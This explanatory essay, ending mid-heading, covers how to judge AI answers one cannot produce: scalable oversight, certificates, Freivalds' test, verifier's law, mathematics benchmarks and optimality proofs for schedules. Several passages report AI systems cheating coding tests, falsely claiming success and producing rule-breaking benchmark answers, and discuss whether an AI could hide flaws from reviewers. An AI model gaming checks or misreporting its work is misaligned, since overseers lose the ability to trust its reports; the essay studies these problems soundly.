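# Grading AI outputs on problems where the human evaluator cannot produce an answer

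## What is the problem of grading an answer one could not have produced?

Grading an answer one could not have produced means deciding whether to accept work one could not do oneself. Patients, clients and managers have long had to do this, and have mostly relied on credentials, second opinions and waiting to see what happens. AI systems have made the problem far more common because they produce proofs, chip layouts, work schedules and game moves faster than people can read them, sometimes at a level no available expert can match.

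Suppose a deputy head asks an AI system for next year's school timetable, with 90 teachers, 60 rooms, 1,400 pupils and a page of rules. Building one by hand would take weeks and might fail, but a short program can check that no teacher is in two rooms at once, that every class fits its room and that each pupil gets the required hours of chemistry. These checks can show that the timetable obeys the written rules, but not whether another timetable would have left pupils with fewer idle hours, because that depends on the timetables the system did not return. The rules may also be incomplete. If nobody wrote down that one teacher cannot manage stairs, a timetable that puts that teacher on the third floor will pass. And if the system replies that no timetable can satisfy all the rules, the deputy head has no timetable to check.

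The deputy head is the *evaluator*, the person or program that accepts, rejects or scores an answer. The AI system is the *generator*, the person or system that produces the answer. The *specification* is the precise set of requirements an answer must meet, here the page of rules, and *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. An evaluator can make a *false acceptance*, where a wrong answer passes a check, or a *false rejection*, where a right answer fails one. Neither error rate means much alone, since an evaluator who rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. How many wrong answers get through also depends on the *base rate*, the share of submitted answers that are correct.

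Many tasks have no written rules for judging success, but people can still grade some of them well. They can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to define what a bus looks like. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Grading becomes a problem on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system nobody has built yet.

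### Three reasons for having no answer of one's own

An evaluator may be unable to produce an answer because they lack the time, because they lack the skill, or because no human knows the answer. The reason determines where the evaluator could get a correct answer for comparison.

With too little time, it could come from the evaluator. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a language model to read hundreds of pages of company records and output a yes or no for each law that the company may have broken. A lawyer could do the same, slowly. So the lawyer can pick some of the laws at random, work those through in full, and use the error rate on the sample as an estimate for the rest. The lawyer can also demand a page reference for every yes. (A no is harder to support, since it rests on hundreds of pages containing nothing relevant.)

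Sampling works here because each yes-or-no answer is independent of the others, but it works much less well on a chain of reasoning. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads Co-Scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one invented claim on the tenth page can invalidate an entire output. A reader who samples nine pages out of ten may miss that claim.

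More time does not make up for a lack of skill. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can spot a first grader's wrong sum, but few can spot an error in doctoral-level mathematics. An evaluator who lacks the skill has to rely on outside expertise, perhaps by paying a specialist to grade a sample or by asking for an explanation in steps small enough to follow. Researchers can test whether these methods work because experts who can grade the answers exist.

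*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with people who lacked either knowledge or time. One group of five answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many of which called for specialist knowledge. A second group of five answered 100 questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, under a five-minute limit. Working alone, four people in each group scored 57% on the exams and 49% on the stories. The fifth scored 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories, and the researchers excluded both because the design needs participants who lack something the model can supply. The others then worked with a chatbot that made frequent mistakes, questioning it however they liked. They beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result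 is encouraging, but it rests on eight people, and the gain could be measured only because the questions had an answer key.

When no human knows the answer, the evaluator has no answer key and cannot hire a specialist who knows it. Google DeepMind describes two cases, one in which the evaluator already had an answer and one in which he did not. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Co-Scientist a question that the Penadés laboratory had spent most of a decade answering, in work it had not yet published. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the laboratory's, and Penadés could see this at once. Gary Peltz of Stanford University had no known answer to compare against when looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates based on the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver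 cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the system's three blocked the scarring. An expert who had graded the system's list by its similarity to Peltz's would have preferred the drugs that failed. The company selected these successes, so they don't show how often the system is wrong. They do show why expert opinion is a weak check when nobody knows the answer, and why the evaluator needs an experiment, a proof or some other test that doesn't depend on anyone's prior beliefs. Agreement among experts cannot replace such a test. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that an ether carried light waves until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to give it up.

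### Three families of check

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes only a moment. Sometimes the generator can make such a check possible by supplying a *certificate*, extra information that makes the answer easy to verify. When such a check exists, the evaluator hardly needs to know how to find the answer.

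A *consistency check* tests whether several answers can all be true together. Bowman and colleagues imagine a group of people without medical training who want sound medical advice from a language model. They might ask their question in many ways and accept only claims the model makes every time and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are correct, because a model that has learned a debunked study's findings may repeat them however the question is phrased.

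A *plausibility check* tests whether an answer looks like a correct one. Huyen's example is a summary of a book that the evaluator has not read. The evaluator can easily reject gibberish, but a coherent summary passes whether or not it matches the book, and the evaluator may have to read the book to find out. A plausibility check can therefore justify rejecting an answer but cannot show that it is correct.

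These families do not correspond one-to-one with the reasons for needing them. The overworked lawyer can use all three. A biologist with a new hypothesis may have only plausibility to judge it by until the laboratory work is done, and somebody must decide before then whether to pay for that work.

### When the grade becomes a reward

Developers also use grades to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, a model writes answers, people or a program that imitates their scoring grade them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Whether an answer is actually correct affects the training only through its score.

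Suppose a model gets 25 of every 100 answers wrong, and the evaluator notices 20 of those errors and misses 5. Training on the evaluator's grades reduces the errors the evaluator notices but does not discourage the other 5. If an unnoticed flaw also makes an answer read better, as a confident sentence that hides a gap in an argument may do, training makes that flaw more common. Meanwhile, the evaluator's rejections fall from 20 towards zero, just as they would if the model had stopped making errors altogether.

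Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue on these grounds that training for human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures fit the argument but cannot prove it, because they include only cases that researchers caught, while the argument concerns errors that go undetected.

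Someone who only uses an AI system has to decide only whether to accept a given answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to *consultancy*, an experimental setup in which a single model argues for its answer and a less capable judge asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. If the user wrongly accepts an answer, the harm is limited to the consequences of acting on it. In training, the same mistake changes the model and affects its answers to people who had no part in the grading. Training does tolerate random grading errors better, because they partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but systematic errors do not cancel out. A user who needs to judge one answer correctly cannot rely on this averaging.

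### Scalable oversight and a principle to test

*Scalable oversight* now refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that surpass them at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, which is a problem of time. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were describing systems that might outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls for a mechanism that stays reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

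Jan Leike, who worked on the problem at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it arises because AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks that machines can do, but not of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate. Leike proposed having AI systems help with the evaluation. This relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", which Leike (2022) stated in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. In the talk's software example, a reviewer may never find a subtle bug in a large program unaided, but can confirm it quickly if somebody names the line and the input that triggers the fault.

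The example shows only that people can confirm a flaw once somebody has found it, which is less than the principle claims. To accept the program, the reviewer needs to know that no serious flaws remain, and Leike conceded in the same talk that the helper might not find them all. The 2022 essay also notes exceptions, such as that it is easier to write one's signature than to judge whether a given scribble is genuine. Researchers dispute how widely the principle applies, so it is best treated as a claim to test separately in each field.

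Progress on the harder cases has been slow. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, and that supervising models whose output they could not understand remained an unsolved problem. Leike's team had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks with little success. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI developer using published scalable oversight protocols in production.

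### Checking as the bottleneck in science

Scientists are already short of checking capacity. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September, combined usage data with a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

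Checking also used up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), Codreanu says that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone saving seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. The type of checking varies by field. Mathematicians and computer scientists review a proof or code. In the physical sciences, checking the output means doing the experiment, as Gamble (2026) observes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

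The figures are self-reported, and Hall notes that the respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent users of AI. A longer backlog could mean that AI systems supply more good ideas than laboratories can handle, or that they supply more ideas that only look good. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, but suspected that most were plausible enough to be worth a place in the queue.

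## When is an answer easier to check than to find?

An answer is easier to check than to find when testing it takes far fewer steps than searching for it. Someone factoring 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn reaches a factor only at the twenty-third prime, while someone given the factors 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The difference hardly matters for numbers this small, but for well-chosen numbers of 600 digits, no published method finds the factors in any practical time, and a laptop can still multiply the factors almost instantly to check them.

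A completed sudoku needs no separate proof that it is correct. Solving one takes a long time because it involves trying many candidates, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The evaluator only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every yes has a certificate that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. "Can these classes fit into these rooms?" is in NP because a valid timetable proves the yes. A smaller class, *P*, contains the questions that a program can answer quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, since an evaluator who can work out the answer can ignore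 the certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check even though no quick method finds them in every case.

### "There is a solution" and "there is no flaw"

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only for yes answers. If the AI system tells the deputy head that no valid timetable exists, a certificate would have to rule out every possible timetable. Similarly, confirming by division that 8,053 is prime means trying all 24 primes below 90. A single exception would disprove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but checking a billion even numbers without finding one does not prove it.

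"This program has no security hole" is a claim of the same kind. It means that none of an enormous number of possible inputs lets an attacker in. One harmful input is enough to refute the claim, but it could still be false after a thousand harmless ones because the rest are untested. The reviewer in Leike's example has the same problem.

Some claims that something doesn't exist have short certificates, once somebody has worked out what form they should take. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime number has one, so an evaluator can confirm that a number is prime without going through a long list of failed divisions. For schedules, a lower bound can prove that no schedule improves on a certain value. A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps that a program can check.

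### Freivalds' test

An evaluator without a certificate can sometimes check an answer by asking random questions. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised such a test for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Each number in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying the entries in a row of the first by the matching entries in a column of the second, then adding the results. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices this way takes a billion multiplications.

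Take a small case. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the generator returns a matrix *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), which has one wrong entry. The evaluator tosses a coin for each entry of a vector *r*, writing 0 or 1, and multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result. If *C* is correct, this must equal *C* times *r*. There are four possible vectors:

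| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

Checking with the vector (1, 0) doesn't reveal the error because it tests only the first column, where *C* is right. Two of the four vectors reveal the error, so one random round has a 50% chance of detecting it.

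Each round of the test catches a wrong product of any size with a probability of at least one half. Let *D* be the difference *C* − *AB*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the one in row *i*. That entry equals *d* × *r<sub>j</sub>* + *s*, where *s* depends only on the other coin tosses. Once those coins are tossed, *s* is fixed, and the entry is *s* if *r<sub>j</sub>* is 0 and *s* + *d* if *r<sub>j</sub>* is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them can be zero, and the test misses the error with a probability of at most 1/2. Over 20 independent rounds, that probability falls to at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes.

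Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about three million multiplications of individual numbers for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. Twenty rounds take about 60 million, or 6% of the work of multiplying the matrices again.

The bound applies even to a product designed to deceive the evaluator, because the randomness comes from the evaluator's coin flips. It fails if the generator can predict those flips. For example, an evaluator who always used (1, 0) would accept any numbers in the second column. Interactive proofs use unpredictable questions to check a much wider range of claims. Some calculations, however, are about as hard to check as to do. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers.

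### Certifying algorithms

Users of ordinary software have to trust the answer it returns. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn and their co-authors proposed that programs should return a certificate, or "witness", with every answer. *GraphTrials* (2024) uses their definition of a *certifying algorithm*, which takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* and a witness *w*. A valid witness proves that *y* is the correct output for *x*. A separate program, the checker, tests whether the witness is valid, and this test must be trivial.

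Suppose a school has to divide its pupils between two exam halls, keeping certain pairs apart. If a division exists, the list of who sits where proves it. If no division exists, a program can prove that too. It might name five pupils, Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve, where the school must separate Ann from Ben, Ben from Cal, Cal from Dee, Dee from Eve, and Eve from Ann. If Ann sits in the first hall, Ben must sit in the second, Cal in the first, Dee in the second and Eve in the first, but Eve can't share a hall with Ann. Every impossible case contains a ring like this with an odd number of pupils, so there is a short proof whether the answer is yes or no. With three halls, nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every impossible case.

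According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues even suggested that every algorithm should be certifying. They wanted it to be easy to see why a witness proves an output correct, and they wanted checkers to be either simple enough to trust or formally verified. Ideally, a checker's running time should grow only in proportion to the combined length of the input, output and witness.

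The developers of LEDA, a library of ready-made algorithms, adopted the idea around 1995 and rewrote all their algorithms to use it. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) observes that an error could then go unnoticed only if a module produced a wrong output and the checker also failed to notice the invalid certificate. When asked who checks the checker, one of the researchers behind *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) used to answer that checkers are simple enough to be assumed correct. The 2013 work replaced that assumption with machine-checked proofs that particular checkers are correct. A checker may still reject a right answer, because a rejection means that either the output or the certificate is faulty.

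### Is checking easier in general?

None of these examples shows that checking is easier for most of the work people want to hand over. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that checking is not generally easier than solving. He says people take the idea from NP, but NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking them is easier than solving them.

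Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but verifying that a program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

The counterexample compares two different tasks, though. The generator has to produce only one program, while the evaluator needs a method that works for every program. If the generator submits a program that prints "hello" and stops, the evaluator can see that it halts. A closer comparison is a number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone can make one, but an evaluator who receives only the number may be unable to confirm that it is the product of two primes. If the generator also supplies the primes, the evaluator can easily check. So whether an answer is easy to check can depend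 on what the evaluator can require the generator to submit with it.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to Wentworth in the comments that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday experience. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Christiano compared the halting problem to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches high. A pile 6.0000001 inches high would be very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, an evaluator who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does.

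Sending work back helps when clear solutions exist and the generator can find one. It helps less when the only known proof of a theorem is 200 pages long, because an evaluator who rejects it is left without a proof. It also doesn't catch wrong answers that look clear, so asking for another try is safe only if the check is already strong. If a reviewer wrongly passes 5% of bad answers and the generator makes 20 independent bad attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' test on each attempt, the chance would be about 1 in 50,000.

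In a related point about people who try to deceive the evaluator, Wentworth argued that reviewing is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that if missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that almost nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a fault. Whether that chance is enough depends on how much harm a single fault can do. It may deter a contractor who fears losing future work, but it is not enough for a reactor controller, whose first failure could be catastrophic.

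Christiano accepted that finding a security hole in software can be extremely hard, because the attacker can hide it in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. But Christiano, like Leike, expected other AI systems to point out the holes for people to confirm. Wentworth objected that holes nobody can recognise would also go unreported, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against them. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. In the entries Christiano had looked at, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody had explained them. That is decent evidence that a critic helps once it has found the trick, but contest entries by human programmers may be a poor guide to what a more capable AI system could hide.

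Another commenter argued that a generator can stay within the part of a subject it understands, whereas an evaluator has to assess whatever it is given. Programmers face this problem when they read other people's code. The evaluator can reduce this disadvantage by restricting what may be submitted. For example, many websites refuse raw web code from their users because harmful code is hard to recognise. They instead accept a simplified markup language that cannot express the dangerous instructions, though this means refusing some harmless code too.

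Wentworth also suspected that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people outsource the tasks whose results they can judge and so remember those tasks. This seems right to me as a criticism of anecdotes. We can test it in mathematics, because mathematicians choose problems that interest them, whether or not the answers are easy to check.

 

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) judge in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, which no easily checked object can settle. If they are right, easy checking is probably no more common in other fields, where correctness is usually less well defined.

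Complexity theory doesn't help with some tasks, because more computing power would not make their answers easier to check. For example, a shopper who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values cannot write down the condition the right fridge would satisfy, so even a flawless proof that one model is best would rest on assumptions the shopper can't confirm. In other cases the evaluator lacks information. If a product made by 100 workers fails, a worker who built one connector may never learn whether that connector caused the failure.

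### Verifier's law

Wei turns the difference between checking and solving into a prediction about AI, called *verifier's law*. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is that a good checker supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Wei lists five conditions:

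- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five criteria. The essay's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes programs, scores them and builds on the best. It has been used on problems such as fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. Such preparation doesn't help with every task. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would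 take years.

As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular ones meet the first four conditions. Wei also concedes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. This is Wentworth's selection problem again, since a record almost entirely of checkable tasks cannot show that AI does worse on the others.

### Benchmarks of unsolved problems

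Benchmarks of unsolved problems with automatic checkers are a harder test of the law, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents 113 problems, ten of which had known solutions. Some require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and others require an object that beats a published record or that nobody has constructed. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved seven of the ten problems with known solutions and six of the 103 open ones.

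One of the six concerns a constant of about 1.77425 that arises in physics. The models found a formula that agrees with the computed value to 140 digits, and an evaluator can confirm the agreement without following any derivation. But a program that computes the constant numerically, or simply contains its digits, will also agree. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model screen the answers for forbidden shortcuts. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 answers that matched the numbers but broke the rules, and these would have been wrongly accepted without the screening. The researchers warn that the screening model makes mistakes too. Even a legitimate formula that matches to 20 digits remains a conjecture until somebody proves it. These problems are fast to check but don't meet Wei's fourth condition.

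Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, runs a similar set. Each problem has its own checking program, which Epoch tests on easier variants with known solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think showed little promise on the 14 problems in the set when it opened in January 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first problem solved by AI, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to prove. Epoch later removed the problem from the set because it judged it not notable enough.

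In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a *Hadamard matrix* of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Order 668 had been the smallest unresolved case since 2005. The announcement was little more than the grid. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) describes checking it on a phone with a short program. The paper also expresses regret that the grid gives almost no clue to how anyone found it. That matters to mathematicians but doesn't affect whether the grid is correct. Epoch AI provisionally credits the solution to AI, based on a report that named three people and Claude.

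The checkers themselves have needed repair. By July 2026 the set had grown to 50 problems, and Epoch AI had withdrawn two others because their checkers would not reliably recognise correct solutions. In September it withdrew another because it was no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for the checker to handle. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. A program can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. This makes the second half of verifier's law hard to refute, because an unsolved problem may be beyond current models or may have no such solution.

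Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this difficulty by asking for formal proofs. Their benchmark has 68 problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model solves one by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The check is close to definitive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 with a budget of $300 per problem, and that four other models had solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. The problems were still hard for the models even though solutions were easy to check, but a score from one month in 2026 is weak evidence about a law that allows several years.

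Results since then have come quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

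These figures support the broad version of the law, since mathematics is one of the most checkable subjects and AI has advanced in it very fast. They count against a narrower version, in which AI succeeds mainly on problems whose answer is an easily checked object. Binder found that, among the top 300 problems, explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. A model trained on checkable problems can apparently apply its skill to problems that nobody has yet made easy to check.

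Formalising a proof in a language such as Lean makes it easy to check, but can be expensive. Epoch AI describes an 18-page AI proof about distances between points whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. Binder estimates that the computing cost averages about $110 for solving a problem and about $940 for formalising a solution. These estimates are rough and come from different sets of problems, but they suggest that formalising an answer can cost several times as much as finding it.

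AI results are less impressive outside mathematics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Wei predicted this kind of unevenness. The difficulty of checking results is only one possible cause, because office work also depends on background knowledge, which a mathematics problem includes in full.

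## How can one tell that a schedule is good without being able to build a better one?

A schedule assigns each job to a time and to a person or machine. To judge one, the evaluator has to ask whether it is *feasible*, meaning that it obeys every rule, and then whether it is *optimal*, meaning that no other feasible schedule is better.

Feasibility is usually easy to check, as with the deputy head's timetable, but optimality is harder. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) points out that calling a solution optimal means claiming both that a solution this good exists and that no better one does. The solution itself proves the first claim. To prove the second, someone has to supply a *lower bound*, a proved limit that no solution can beat.

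### Two examples on two machines

Suppose a workshop has two identical machines and five jobs that take 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 hours. Each machine does one job at a time, and jobs can't be split. An AI system assigns the 7-hour and 6-hour jobs to one machine and the rest to the other, so the machines finish at hours 13 and 12. The jobs total 25 hours, but two machines can do only 24 hours of work by hour 12. Since every job lasts a whole number of hours, no schedule can finish before hour 13, so the AI's schedule is optimal.

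With five jobs, the evaluator could also have tried all 16 ways of dividing them between the machines. With 50 jobs there are more than 500 trillion ways, but adding up the hours is still quick.

Now suppose there are three jobs of 5 hours each and two machines. The jobs total 15 hours, or 7.5 per machine, which rounds up to a lower bound of 8. The AI system returns a schedule of 10 hours. From these two numbers, the evaluator cannot tell whether a shorter schedule exists or the bound is too low. The schedule is in fact optimal, because two of the three jobs must share a machine, and together they take 10 hours.

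A cleverer argument doesn't always give a higher bound. In the first example, two of the three longest jobs must share a machine, so any schedule takes at least 6 + 5 = 11 hours, but adding up the work gave a bound of 13 hours. It therefore makes sense to calculate several bounds and keep the highest.

*RCShift* (2026) uses a check of this kind for job shops, where each job is a chain of steps on different machines. The generator supplies a complete schedule and three lower bounds on the finishing time, based on the chain of steps within a job, the workload of the machines, and the earliest times at which work may start. One checker confirms that the schedule is feasible and recalculates its finishing time, and another recalculates the bounds. The best finishing time in the family of schedules under consideration must lie between the highest bound and this schedule's finishing time. *RCShift*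 sorts finishing times into three bands: up to 24, 25 to 36, and 37 or more. If the schedule takes 34 and the highest bound is 26, the evaluator knows that the best time is in the middle band, which may be enough to make a decision even without the exact time.

### Optimality gaps and duality

A *solver*, a program that searches for an optimal solution, tracks the length of the shortest schedule it has found and the highest lower bound it has proved on the length of any schedule. It stops when the two are equal. If it runs out of time first, it reports the *optimality gap*, usually the difference between the two as a percentage of the length of the schedule it found. For the three 5-hour jobs, a schedule of 10 hours and a bound of 8 hours give a gap of 20%. No schedule can be more than 20% shorter, and in fact none is shorter. The gap is the most the evaluator could gain by looking further,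 and the actual gain may be smaller or zero.

Many lower bounds come from *linear programming*, a method for minimising a weighted sum of quantities, such as a total cost, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those quantities. Suppose a café needs at least 2 people in the morning, 8 at lunch and 3 in the evening. An early shift covers the morning and lunch and costs £90, while a late shift covers lunch and the evening and costs £110. An AI system proposes five early shifts and three late ones, for a total of £780.

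To prove that no rota is cheaper, the system can put a price on each person needed: £0 in the morning, £90 at lunch and £20 in the evening. An early shift then provides £90 worth of cover and a late shift £110 worth, so neither provides more than it costs. The café needs 2 × £0 + 8 × £90 + 3 × £20 = £780 worth of cover, so any rota that meets those needs must cost at least £780.

The manager can check this without knowing how the system found the rota or the prices. Any prices give a valid bound as long as none is negative and no shift provides cover worth more, at those prices, than the shift costs. Poor prices give a weak bound. For example, a price of £45 in every period meets both conditions but proves only that a rota must cost at least 13 × £45 = £585, which leaves a gap of 25% for the same optimal rota.

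Finding the best prices is also a linear program, called the *dual* of the original. If the café could use fractions of a shift, the highest bound from the dual would always equal the lowest possible cost, but real schedules rarely allow fractions. If the workshop could split its three 5-hour jobs, they would take 7.5 hours, so no set of prices can prove a bound above 7.5. Solvers close the remaining gap by *branch and bound*. They divide the problem into cases, such as "job A goes before job B" and "job B goes before job A", and calculate a lower bound for each. They discard a case once its bound shows that it cannot beat the best solution so far.

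### Two famous proofs of optimality

A 1963 book on industrial scheduling included a job-shop problem with ten jobs and ten machines. ScheduleOpt, a collection of test problems, credits the chapter containing it to Fisher and Thompson. Each job has to visit the machines in its own fixed order. Each machine could take its ten jobs in 3,628,800 different orders, so there are about 4 × 10<sup>65</sup> combinations across the ten machines, many of which are impossible to carry out.

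By the mid-1980s researchers had a schedule lasting 930 time units for a job-shop problem with ten machines. Anyone could check that it was feasible, but nobody could rule out a schedule of 929. *An Algorithm for Solving the Job-Shop Problem* (Carlier and Pinson, 1989) ruled it out by branch and bound, 26 years after the problem appeared. Its method is based on single-machine problems. Ignoring the queues at the other nine machines cannot make the best schedule longer, so the best time for the easier problem is a lower bound for the full one. The method also fixes the order of two jobs wherever the opposite order would take too long, which leaves fewer cases to search.

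The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 1954 Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson solved it for 49 US cities and used the dual to give a proof of optimality that a reader could check by hand. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) provides a proof for a far larger case. The "cities" in that case come from a chip application at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*.

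A program that offers no guarantee of optimality had found a tour of 142,382,641 units. The first lower bound in the proof is about 142,381,678, which leaves a gap of 963 units, or 0.0007%. Most evaluators would accept a tour that close to the bound. But the size of a gap is a poor guide to the work needed to close it. A one-sentence argument closed the 20% gap for the three jobs, while proving this tour optimal took 136 years of processor time.

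The certificate contains the tour, a tree of cases that covers every possible tour, and dual prices for each case. A checking program confirms that the bound for every case is above 142,382,640. All the distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. The check took 569 hours on one processor, about 1/2,000 of the time the search took. Nearly all of that time was spent confirming 826 unusual constraints, and the bounds for the cases took 70 seconds.

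### When the solver is wrong

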